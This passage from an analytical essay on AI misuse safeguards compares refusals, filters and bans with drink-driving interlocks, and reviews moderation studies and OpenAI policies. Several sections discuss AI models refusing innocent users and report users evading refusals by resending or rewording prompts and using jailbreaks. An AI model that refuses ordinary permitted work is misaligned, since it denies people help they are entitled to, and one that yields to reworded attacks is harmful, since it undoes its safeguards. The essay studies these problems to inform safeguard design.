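To tell displacement from deterrence, researchers need a measure of misuse that does not depend on which model people use. Arrest records serve this purpose for drink-driving. For scams, researchers could track the payment accounts, phone numbers and websites that an operation used before the ban. If these stay active, the operation has probably moved to other tools. If not, the scammers may have stopped, or they may have replaced everything investigators could recognise. Victims' reports could help distinguish these two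 cases, though many victims never report a scam.

Providers could also compare records. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, under the name "A2Z", because both companies had published details. The order of the disclosures does not show that OpenAI's ban drove the actor to Anthropic, because the actor may have been using Anthropic's models all along. To find out, the companies would need to compare when the actor first used each service. If it first used Anthropic's models shortly after OpenAI's ban, that would be much better evidence of displacement than its appearance in both companies' reports. Such comparisons would require care with users' private data, and they would still miss any use of open-weight models.

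Researchers can also study what happens when one company suddenly changes its rules. If a provider tightens its controls on a known date and similar requests then rise at its competitors, some users have probably moved. If requests don't rise, that is weaker evidence of deterrence, since people could have moved to open-weight models instead. Researchers could also look for a change in attacks or scams at the same time, but they would have to rule out other causes, such as a police operation or the release of a new model.

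A randomised trial would give a clearer answer for less dangerous misuse. A provider could randomly assign borderline accounts to a warning or a suspension, then work with other companies and outside investigators to compare later misuse across services. An intention-to-treat analysis would show whether suspension reduces misuse more than a warning does. No responsible provider could run such a trial with people trying to build a weapon, so the evidence would remain weakest for the most dangerous misuse.

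## What AI restrictions do to the people who meet them

No published study appears to follow AI users after a restriction ends, so AI has no counterpart to the Maryland trials. The nearest evidence comes from chat logs, social media moderation, a warning system on a pornography site and experiments with students. Most of it covers people who were still restricted or who had lost a helpful tool.

### Four ways an AI restraint can end

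An interlock normally works until a technician removes it from the car, but an AI restraint can end in at least four ways. Each would give researchers a different group of people to follow.

When a provider relaxes a rule, for example by letting a chatbot write violent fiction that it used to refuse, it also changes what counts as misuse. Requests for violent fiction no longer break a rule, so recorded violations will fall even if people request it more often. Drunk driving, by contrast, is still a crime after an interlock is removed, so a conviction means the same thing before and after. Users may also not notice that a rule has changed. Someone who stopped asking after three refusals may never learn that a fourth request would have succeeded, and a researcher could mistake that ignorance for a carryover effect.

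Providers grant higher access tiers to users they already trust, so low misuse afterwards would be almost no evidence of what those users had learned under the lower tier. The same selection problem arose with Alberta's interlock volunteers.

A user may also switch to an unrestricted model. This is displacement, because the first model's restrictions are still in place, much like a driver with an interlock borrowing a car without one. The people who switch probably include many who wanted what the first model refused, so comparing them with the users who stayed would suggest a rebound even if the refusals had changed nobody's behavior.

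Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This resembles disconnecting an interlock, except that no technician checks the log afterward. Many people who use a stripped model downloaded it from somebody else and may never have encountered the original refusals, so there may be no earlier period of restricted use to compare with their current use.

A follow-up study would be easiest to run on a rule change or a new access tier, because only those happen on a date the provider knows and while the user is still in its records.

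### Where the comparison with interlocks fails

Unlike interlocks, AI refusals and filters apply to everyone and have to infer from text what a person wants. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues wrote 45 requests that could each come from a harmless or a malicious user. For example, someone who asks for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group. No filter that reads only the request can tell these two users apart, because they typed the same words, whereas a better breath sensor can make an interlock more accurate. The rest of the conversation or the user's history could help the filter if either held any clue.

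Many of the people an AI control blocks were not misusing the system, so suppression and carryover do not apply to them. A refusal can only change their lawful use, perhaps by discouraging them from pursuing a subject or using a product.

Some blocked users are in serious distress. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal plans or intent. With 700 million weekly users in July 2025, that is about a million people a week. Ni and Yang argue that a chatbot that suddenly ends such a conversation can leave the person feeling rejected and less willing to seek help. This is an untested hypothesis, supported by one user's account and ideas from counselling. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, some users had later decided that the refusal was sensible,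 others had given up on the chatbot, and one had switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

AI controls are also less consistent than interlocks. An interlock blocks almost every breath sample well above its alcohol limit, and trying again five minutes later rarely helps, because the body clears alcohol slowly. A chatbot may refuse a request and then answer it when the user sends it again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story-writing requests in chat logs, found that 17% of sensitive prompts sent after a refusal repeated the earlier text, compared with 8% of those sent after other replies. For the average user, about a third of the repeats sent after a refusal got past it.

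Rauch and colleagues proposed that conditioning explains Maryland's lasting effect. Such conditioning depends on the device responding the same way every time. If a chatbot refuses at first but complies on the second or third attempt, people learn to keep trying.

### How people judge a refusal

Zheng and colleagues also ran the most detailed experiment on how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 request-and-reply pairs. For each pair, the participant read a request with an assigned motive, harmless or malicious, and then a reply the researchers had prepared in advance. The reply was one of five types: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of help with a safer topic, a partial answer or a full answer. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how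 helpful and how frustrating the reply was, and said how willing they were to use the chatbot again.

Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Every kind of refusal lowered the positive ratings, but partial answers lowered them less than half as much as flat refusals did. Overall, the assigned motive had little influence on the ratings, and whether the reply matched what the participant had expected mattered far more.

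The experiment measured how participants perceived a single reply and did not track their later behaviour. The participants were also playing a role. Someone who pretends to want material for harassment loses nothing when the answer is vague, whereas a real harasser might get annoyed and look elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether people stayed in role.

Partial answers, as Zheng and colleagues define them, stay general and leave out the usable details without telling the user that anything is missing. Someone with a harmful aim gets less help and may not realise why. This could suppress misuse quite well, but people can't learn a rule from a restraint they haven't noticed. Partial answers are the kind of refusal that users mind least, but they may also teach users the least. Nobody has tested this directly, though some evidence from Facebook is consistent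 with it.

### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured behaviour instead of opinions, using two large public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The same model sometimes refuses one user and answers another who sent almost the same prompt. This difference is close to random, so a researcher can compare what the two users do next.

Kireyev applied this to 15 models. For about half of those with precise enough estimates, a refusal clearly lowered the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no distinguishable effect. For one of these models, refusals seemed to increase engagement, but Kireyev traced this to persistent users retrying the refused request.

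These figures don't measure changes in misuse. A user who leaves after a refusal may have dropped a bad idea or taken it to another model. The user may also be a nurse who had a fair question about overdoses and gave up on the chatbot. A user who stays may have moved on to something harmless or may be rewording the request to get past the refusal. The logs are also partly out of date, since LMSYS-Chat-1M is from 2023 and newer models may refuse different things.

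Refusals don't seem to trigger most jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* looked at chains of related story prompts and found that in 83% of the chains containing a jailbreak, the opening prompt was one. Most of these users had arrived with a plan, but they may have made it because of refusals in earlier conversations, which an analysis of single chains would miss.

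### Deleted comments on Facebook

Social media companies have followed users for longer after a block. The best of this research compares people just above and just below a threshold, as the New South Wales interlock study did. Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score is above one threshold, the software hides the comment from most readers. If it is above a higher threshold, the software deletes the comment and sends the user a warning.

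*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these thresholds to study 412 million comments by American adults between June and August 2022. The table shows the effect of a deletion on users with no recent violation. Each row gives the total change per user since the deletion.

| Days since deletion | Comments posted | Comments later hidden or deleted |
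|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.6 fewer | 0.12 fewer |
| 14 | 5.7 fewer | 0.14 fewer |
| 21 | 4.0 fewer (not significant) | 0.20 fewer |
| 28 | 2.0 fewer (not significant) | 0.19 fewer |

In the first week, users just below the deletion threshold posted an average of 13 comments each, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user. Compared with those averages, a deletion cut commenting by about a third and rule-breaking by about half. Rule-breaking fell partly because people commented less, but the rate per comment also fell by roughly a quarter.

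Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on rule-breaking as long-lasting because it was still present after 28 days, when the fall in commenting had faded. But these figures are running totals, so a user who behaved better for one week and then returned to old habits would still have a lower total at the end of the month. About 0.12 of the 0.19 effect had appeared by day seven, and the margin of error at 28 days, from 0.09 to 0.29, is wide enough that there may have been no further improvement after that. The 28-day figure also covers far fewer users than the seven-day one. The study is good evidence that a deletion with a warning reduced rule-breaking over the following month and that no rebound cancelled the gain, but weaker evidence that people were still behaving better in the fourth week.

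Facebook's software also kept checking comments throughout, so these users were like drivers who still have the interlock. The software's decisions were also the measure of rule-breaking, so someone who learned to phrase threats in ways it missed would appear to have reformed.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author's later behavior, possibly because the author didn't know it had been hidden. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a warning only for deletions. If so, hiding the comment limited the harm it did without teaching its author anything. But the hidden comments were also milder than the deleted ones, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.

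In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also seemed to reduce later rule-breaking by other participants, probably because they had less to react to. This part of the benefit would not carry over to a private conversation with a chatbot, which has no other participants.

### Explained removals on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteer moderators and automated accounts remove posts and do not always explain why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users whose posts had been removed a few hours earlier. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why their post had been removed. People who had received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to see the removal as fair and to be willing to post again.

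Explanations also seem to affect behaviour. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) linked explanations to users' later posts and removals in a sample of 32 million posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction in later rule-breaking. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) covers a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts. It reports that users who had a post removed went on to break the rules less often, and improved more when they got an explanation or guidance.

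Moderators did not explain removals at random. They may have explained them more often to users who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and those users would probably have improved anyway. Communities that explained their decisions may also have had clearer rules.

Removal messages seem to help least with the worst content. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, followed users after 11.8 million removal messages between 2021 and 2025. They scored each user's compliance from 0 to 1, where complying meant neither posting much less nor continuing to have an unusually large share of posts removed. Average compliance was 0.88 after removals for formatting mistakes and 0.77 after removals for harmful or illegal content. More people in the harmful-content group withdrew, and more reoffended.

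Zhou and colleagues conclude that messages can stop people who post harmful content from taking part, but can't readily steer them towards acceptable posts. People who appear to have stopped in this data could instead have opened a new account or left for another site.

Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more repeat violations, and the link was over four times as strong for harmful content as for account problems such as being too new to post. This is consistent with the studies that favour explanations. Nearly everyone in the data had received some kind of message, so the comparison was between long and short ones, and messages that gave a clear reason were associated with fewer repeat violations overall. Moderators may also write their longest messages to people who are already arguing with them.

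Only about 1% of the removals involved harmful or illegal content, and nearly half concerned account problems. The Reddit evidence is therefore mostly about people who didn't know a rule, like the drivers who didn't realize they were still over the limit the next morning until they failed a breath test. Explaining the rule informs these people, but not users who already know it and want to break it.

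### The warning chatbot that went off for a month

In one case, researchers did measure misuse after part of an online restraint ended. Since early 2021, Pornhub has shown British users a warning when a search suggests an interest in sexual images of children. In March 2022, a chatbot with pre-written replies began appearing with the warning. It told people that such images were illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. The chatbot was off from 6 July to 3 August 2023, but the warning still appeared.

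Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, a study led from the University of Tasmania, compared three Julys.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, chatbot off | 0.088% |

Flagged searches were 20% lower than in July 2021 while the chatbot was on, and 13% lower after it was turned off. Interpreted like the results of an interlock study, these figures would mean that about two-thirds of the chatbot's benefit lasted after its removal.

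That reading assumes that nothing else changed in two years. Flagged searches fell over the whole project, so the 2023 figure might have been below the 2021 one even without the chatbot. The wording of the warning also changed twice in the two months before the chatbot was switched off. After the chatbot was switched back on, the rate of flagged searches was not statistically different from the rate in the original warning-only period, which is odd if the chatbot had been reducing them. That last stage lasted only about four weeks, though, so the result may not mean much.

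The site also counted searches rather than people. Some of those who searched in July 2023 had probably never seen the chatbot, so their behaviour can't show whether the chatbot had a lasting effect.

Scanlan and colleagues had better data on what happened within a browsing session. Of almost 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning over a year, 82% triggered only one. The researchers treat this as a sign that people stopped, and some surely did. But a person whose innocent search matched the list would also trigger only one warning. So would someone who went to another site after the warning, or who came back in a private browser window, which the site would record as a new session. The researchers say it is still unclear whether people went elsewhere, including to the dark web.

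Few people took up the chatbot's offer of help. It appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and about 68 calls or chats. Those contacts may still matter a great deal, given how serious the offence is, but they are far too few to explain a 20% fall in searches. If the chatbot caused the fall, it did so mainly by deterring people from searching.

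### What a tutoring chatbot leaves behind

In education, researchers have randomly assigned people to use an AI tool, then taken it away and tested them. The tool was an aid rather than a restraint, but one version withheld some help.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed a mathematics topic with their teacher, practised on a set of problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes. Others had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, which would give the answer if asked. A third group had a tutoring version that gave hints but held back the full solution.

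| Tool during practice | Practice score | Exam score without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each chatbot score is the average for the classes without a chatbot plus the estimated effect of the tool. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse in the exam than those who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutor did much better than the group without AI in practice, but only about as well in the exam.

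Students most often asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch and missed the practice they needed. The chatbot's mistakes seem a less likely cause. It solved the problems correctly only about half the time, but students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it had made more errors of logic.

The tutor withheld answers, but teachers had also given it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of its better result came from the restriction. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how students would have done a month later.

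Other experiments suggest that how people use a tool matters at least as much as whether they have it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, when nobody had AI. Students who had mainly asked for explanations seemed to keep their advantage, while those who had let the AI write for them lost theirs. But the second group probably had fewer than ten people, and the students had chosen how to use the AI.

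Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI tool in different ways, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Steering raised later test scores in four experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. There is also evidence that AI help can weaken effort. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse on later tasks without it.

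These results fit the speed-limiter trials, where drivers stopped watching the speedometer because the car limited their speed. People get less practice at a task when a tool takes it over, but they can keep the skill if the tool makes them do part of the work.

But people often misuse AI for reasons other than a lack of skill. A scammer who gets round a filter already knows what to do and wants to do it, unlike a student who wants to solve a problem but can't without the chatbot. The school results are more relevant to people who misuse AI through poor judgement. Suppose an employee pastes patients' records into a chatbot without realising that this breaks privacy law. A filter that silently removes the names protects the patients, but the employee is likely to do the same thing with the next tool. If the filter returns the text with a request to remove anything that identifies a patient,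 the employee gets some practice at spotting such details.

The students were also poor judges of what they had learned. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did worse than the group without AI but did not think they had, and those who used the tutor wrongly believed they had done better. The British drivers who thought they had become more careful made a similar mistake. Studies of the lasting effects of an AI restraint should therefore not depend on users' own reports.

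### A study that would follow users after removal

A provider could learn much more by imposing a temporary limit on some users and watching what they do after it ends. Fake product reviews would be a reasonable test case, because they are harmful but not too dangerous for an experiment.

The provider would randomly assign accounts that it had caught producing fake reviews to one of three groups. The first would get a warning. The second would get the same warning and a much stricter filter on anything resembling a review. The third would get the strict filter with a short explanation each time it blocked something. After three months, the provider would return everyone to its normal filter and tell them so. Researchers would count fake reviews over the following year.

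This avoids the problem of a rule change that redefines misuse, because fake reviews would be against the rules throughout. Kireyev notes that ethical and practical limits make it hard for AI companies to test refusals by switching them off for some users. This approach avoids part of the ethical problem, because nobody would get a weaker safeguard than the provider normally applies.

The researchers should count every new offence by every account, not just the first, and should keep each account in its originally assigned group even if it closed or became inactive. Reviewers who don't know which group an account was in should judge a sample of conversations, since the filter's own scores would miss anyone who had learned to word requests around it. The researchers should also record how much lawful work each group did, because the strict filter might cut fake reviews by a quarter but also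 drive away half the honest shopkeepers whom the provider had flagged by mistake.

If 6% of the warned accounts produced fake reviews again within a year, and the filter lowered that share by a quarter, the study would need about 3,500 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Maryland's two-year trial had fewer than 1,000 drivers in each group, which is one reason its main result was so uncertain. A large AI provider might find enough accounts within a few months.

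A cheaper study is also possible, without random assignment. Filters have thresholds, as Facebook's do, and providers sometimes change them. A researcher could take users whose requests had scored just above and just below the old threshold, wait until the provider loosened the filter, and compare the two groups' later requests. Both groups would then face the same filter, so a difference in misuse would be a carryover or a rebound. But one or two blocked requests are much less likely to change somebody than two years of breath tests, so finding no effect would be weak evidence about longer restrictions.

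Neither design would track people who switch to other companies' models. The review sites could help by reporting whether the same sellers kept receiving fake reviews after the accounts became inactive. For other kinds of misuse, researchers could recruit volunteers to share their conversations from every AI service they used. Researchers might learn a good deal this way about ordinary users who switch because a refusal annoyed them, but they would learn much less about people with something to hide, who are unlikely to sign up.

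## Should a safeguard teach or only block?

Every safeguard on an AI system blocks something. A provider can also try to change the people it blocks, for example by explaining a refusal or warning a user before a ban. Some of the evidence from cars suggests this is worth trying, but there is a reasonable case for only blocking.

### The case for only blocking

The argument has four premises:

1. Restraints prevent a great deal of misuse while they are on, and the evidence for this is strong.
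2. Their teaching effects are small or uncertain.
3. An AI control, unlike an interlock, never has to come off.
4. Explanations help people evade the control, and they lecture people who did nothing wrong.

If all four are true, a provider should put its effort into better blocking and keep its refusals short.

There is good evidence that blocking prevents misuse of cars. Interlocks typically cut re-arrests by about two-thirds while fitted, and a randomised trial found nearly the same reduction. But a chatbot user can switch to an unrestrained system far more easily than a driver can, so blocking the same share of attempts might prevent much less misuse. One argument for blocking is that providers can test it before releasing a model. They can send the model thousands of harmful requests, count the dangerous answers and improve the filter, whereas nobody can test in advance whether a refusal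 will change what people do next year. However, this only measures how well the filter blocks, not how much misuse it prevents overall.

A two-year interlock programme probably lowers drink-driving by a fifth to a third after the device is removed, while speed limiters seem to produce no lasting improvement. Nobody has measured the equivalent for AI safeguards. The lasting effects on drivers came from two years of breath tests or, in Florida, from weeks of therapy, so a one-sentence explanation from an AI may have no effect at all, however many people read it. Supporters of teaching might argue that if it has even a tiny effect, it is worth including, because it is easy to provide and would reach hundreds of millions of users.

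Some AI controls end, which weakens the claim that they can be permanent. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI is restricting what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, even when a question appears harmless. A user who turns 18 presumably gets the adult rules, regardless of what they asked for at 17.

A control can also stay in place while somebody else releases an equally capable model without it, which for a would-be attacker is much the same as removing the control. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. The best reply for the blocking side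 is that a temporary block is still valuable, because defenders can repair their systems in the meantime and the attacks it prevents stay prevented. Trying to persuade attackers to behave before the window closes is unlikely to work better.

Explanations can do harm. If a refusal names the exact detail it leaves out, a would-be poisoner learns what to look up. An explanation can also insult an innocent user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A model that begins with ethical questions instead of the plan violates OpenAI's guidance. When few users mean harm, most of those lectured are innocent, just as most drivers would be sober if every car had an alcohol detector.

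But a safeguard can explain a refusal without lecturing the user or helping them evade it. "I can't help with doses meant to hurt someone, but I can explain how to store this medicine safely" states a rule and gives away nothing. Bare refusals also leak information, since a patient evader can find the boundary by trying different wordings. The argument for only blocking still has merit on the most dangerous subjects, such as weapons design, where even a general reason may be informative. That supports saying almost nothing on those subjects and giving short, plain explanations elsewhere.

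### The case for teaching as well

People who want safeguards to teach also want them to keep blocking misuse. They argue for teaching because restraints leave gaps, people can reach systems that have none, and some misuse is careless or impulsive and can be unlearned.

In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that training can never cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Providers should often respond to such gaps by improving the filter. But when a harmless user and a malicious one type the same words, a stricter filter blocks both, because it has to infer a purpose that the user already knows. If users learn not to make the harmful request, they close a gap that no filter could close without also blocking honest people.

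The premise about unrestrained systems is well supported for criminals and propagandists, who OpenAI found may use different AI models at different stages of one operation. They are also the people least likely to learn from a refusal, which is the best objection to using them as a reason to teach. But the premise can also apply to people with no wish to escape a filter, such as an office worker who uses one assistant at work, another at home and a third on a phone. The worker can apply a rule learned from the first assistant to all three, even though that assistant's filter covers only its own product.

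There is some evidence that people can learn to avoid careless misuse. Reddit users mostly complied after moderators removed posts for formatting mistakes, and drivers in New South Wales said they had learned how long alcohol stays in the body. The misuse that teaching prevents is often the least serious, but an employee who carelessly uploads medical records can do serious damage, and there may be far more careless users than malicious ones.

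The two arguments are largely compatible. Someone can believe that most of a safeguard's benefit comes from blocking and still want it to explain its refusals, provided that explaining them doesn't weaken the block, which depends on who is asking.

### Careless, impulsive and determined misusers

The case for teaching is strongest for careless misusers, who don't know the rule or don't see that it applies. An employee who uploads medical records, for example, may need only an explanation of the refusal and a safer way to do the job.

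An impulsive misuser knows the rule and would probably regret breaking it. Suppose a teenager, furious with a classmate, asks for a humiliating fake photograph at midnight. The teenager already knows this is cruel, so stating the rule adds little, but a block that holds until the anger passes could prevent the incident. The anger may return next month, though, while the teenager is using a different app, and then a habit of putting the phone down would help. Some drivers with ignition interlocks seem to have formed similar habits, but whether AI refusals can produce them is unknown.

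Two measures that OpenAI announced in October 2026 might suit impulsive users because both create a delay. Reuters reports that ChatGPT can now end a conversation in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. The measures are less suited to someone who has been brooding for weeks, since a pause of a few days may change nothing.

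A determined fraudster already knows that fraud is illegal, so explaining the rule is useless, and explaining what triggered the filter may help with the next attempt. For determined misusers, it makes sense for a safeguard to only block, and for companies to ban them and share information with each other.

A provider usually can't tell from one request which of these people it is dealing with, but the next request gives a clue. Careless users will tend to accept the safer alternative, impulsive ones may drop the subject, and determined ones will reword the request. Honest users whose requests the filter wrongly blocked will also reword them. A reasonable approach would be to give everyone a brief explanation at first, except on the most dangerous subjects, and to stop explaining once somebody has tried several versions of the same harmful request.

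### A simple model of the choice

A small formula shows when teaching is worth more than better blocking:

Misuse = m[f(1 − s) + (1 − f)(1 − c)]

Here m is the number of harmful acts there would be with no restraint, and f is the share of them that would take place under the restraint. The restraint blocks a share s of those acts. The other acts would take place elsewhere, on another AI model or after the restraint comes off. The carryover, c, is the share of these other acts that people don't commit because they learned something from the restraint.

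Suppose m is 100, f is 0.8, s is 0.9 and c is zero. Then 80 of the acts fall under the restraint, which blocks 72 and lets 8 through. The other 20 happen elsewhere, so 28 acts take place in total. The table compares two ways of improving on this, first with 80% of misuse under the restraint and then with 99%.

| | f = 0.8 | f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (s = 0.9, c = 0) | 28 | 10.9 |
| Better blocking (s = 0.95) | 24 | 6.0 |
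| Some teaching (c = 0.25) | 23 | 10.7 |

When a fifth of misuse happens elsewhere, a carryover of 25% prevents slightly more misuse than halving the number of acts that get past the filter, but when only 1% happens elsewhere, it prevents almost none. In general, raising s by one percentage point prevents as much misuse as raising c by f/(1 − f) points, which is 4 points when f is 0.8 and 99 points when f is 0.99.

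A carryover of 25% is generous for an AI system, since it is close to what Maryland's drivers showed after two years. At 18%, the average of the two Maryland trials, misuse falls to 24.4, slightly higher than with better blocking. At 5%, which still seems optimistic for a few explained refusals, it falls only to 27.

Better blocking has a weakness too, because a stricter filter may drive people away. If raising s to 0.95 also lowers f from 0.8 to 0.75, total misuse rises to 28.75. The stricter filter reduces total misuse only if f stays above about 0.76. This assumes that everyone who leaves continues their misuse elsewhere, but some won't.

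The model also gives a limit on how much explanations can help evaders before they do more harm than good. With f at 0.8, the benefit of a 25% carryover outweighs the harm if the explanations reduce the filter's success rate by less than about 6 percentage points. With f at 0.99, a drop of a quarter of a percentage point cancels the benefit.

A provider that judges its safeguards by its own logs will choose blocking over teaching, even when teaching would prevent more misuse. In the starting case with f at 0.8, at most 8 of the 28 harmful acts appear in the provider's logs. Better blocking halves that number. Teaching with a carryover of 25% prevents more misuse but leaves the logs unchanged, because all of the improvement happens elsewhere.

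### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious flaw is that it gives every harmful act equal weight, whether it is a fake review or an engineered pandemic. Suppose that 99 of the 100 acts each do one unit of harm and the last does 10,000. Teaching that stopped a quarter of the small acts would prevent about 25 units of harm, while making the large act one percentage point less likely would prevent 100 on average. For rare catastrophic misuse, the case for blocking is much stronger, because the people involved are likely to be determined and one failure could do more harm than teaching careless users prevents.

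A better filter helps only if the attacker has to use the filtered system. If a freely downloadable model offers the same help, the filter may do little more than delay the attacker. In that case, keeping the dangerous capability out of downloadable models would matter more than either the filter or the explanation.

The model also uses a single value for c, although c depends on who commits the outside misuse. Suppose that determined people commit 15 of the 20 outside acts and learn nothing, while careless people commit the other five and halve their misuse. The carryover is then 12.5%, and total misuse falls from 28 to 25.5. A provider that tested its explanations on typical users would overestimate the benefit, because typical users do not commit most of the outside misuse.

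However, the formula understates the benefit of teaching because it counts improvement only outside the restraint. People who have learned something should also make fewer harmful requests inside it. If a 25% improvement applied everywhere, misuse would fall from 28 to 21 with f at 0.8, and from 10.9 to about 8.2 with f at 0.99. Better blocking would still reduce misuse more than teaching with f at 0.99, but by a much smaller margin.

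Finally, the model leaves out lawful use. A filter that blocks 95% of misuse may do so by turning away many more honest people than one that blocks 90%. Those people lose something even if the count of harmful acts is zero.

### Refusals that explain or partly help

AI companies have been moving away from bare refusals, mainly to serve honest users better. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, uses the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. The request doesn't show which, so a model trained only to comply or refuse risks either helping a bomber or turning away a student.

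OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe completion, judges the answer instead of the person. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from examples to reason about the safety policy. It then practises writing answers, and each answer's score falls with the severity of any unsafe content and rises if the answer is helpful, directly or indirectly. A model trained this way might explain the general principles of firework safety but leave out figures that would help someone build a device.

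On questions with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5 gave safer answers than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Its remaining mistakes were less severe, and it was much more helpful. The two models differed in many other ways, but controlled experiments also showed an advantage.

In terms of the model above, safe completion is mostly a better way of blocking. The researchers measured what the answers contained, so their results don't show whether users later behaved better. Safe completion can teach a careless user where the limit is only if the reply makes clear that something was left out.

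In the same paper as their experiment on reactions to refusals, Zheng and colleagues tested nine leading models and found that they mostly gave flat or explained refusals rather than partial answers. They also tested six reward models, which are programs that score a model's replies during training, and found that these undervalued partial answers. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would steer it away from the kind of refusal that users minded least.

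*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method closer to teaching. It aims to have the model refuse the same requests as before, but explain the refusal and suggest something constructive. Separating the decision to refuse from the wording of the reply is a good idea because researchers could then vary the explanation without changing what the filter blocks. If misuse changed, they would know that the explanation was responsible.

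### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company defines support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which sounds like a commitment to teaching.

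Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to raise such considerations and "help the user reflect", but not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz bluntly summarizes this as saying that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

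This is a sensible way to treat an impulsive person whose choice mainly affects themselves. Holding the email for a minute gives the user time to reconsider and leaves the decision to them. It works less well for a user who wants to hurt somebody else, because a model shouldn't help such a person reflect and then supply the instructions anyway. For those cases, OpenAI relies on hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override. In its March account of the Model Spec, the company reserves these rules mainly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions.

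OpenAI therefore blocks the most dangerous requests, encourages reflection on some regrettable ones, and avoids moralising about lawful but controversial ones such as the tobacco plan. This matches the distinction between determined, impulsive and innocent users fairly well, though OpenAI sorts requests by subject, not by who is asking. The difficult cases lie in between, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do when the values conflict. Overall, he considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one.

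### Warnings before bans

A warning gives a misuser a chance to change before losing access. OpenAI's help pages list three steps: a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. For some violations, the company gives the user a deadline to fix the problem and may close the account if the user misses it. A user can get a warning even for trying to get round a safety filter, although OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also allow the company to withdraw access for that.

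The steps don't apply when someone uses OpenAI's tools to help commit violence. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) promises "zero tolerance" in such cases. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. If they decide the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police if there is an imminent and credible threat to others. OpenAI doesn't try to reform the user at this point, which seems right, because someone given a second chance could kill.

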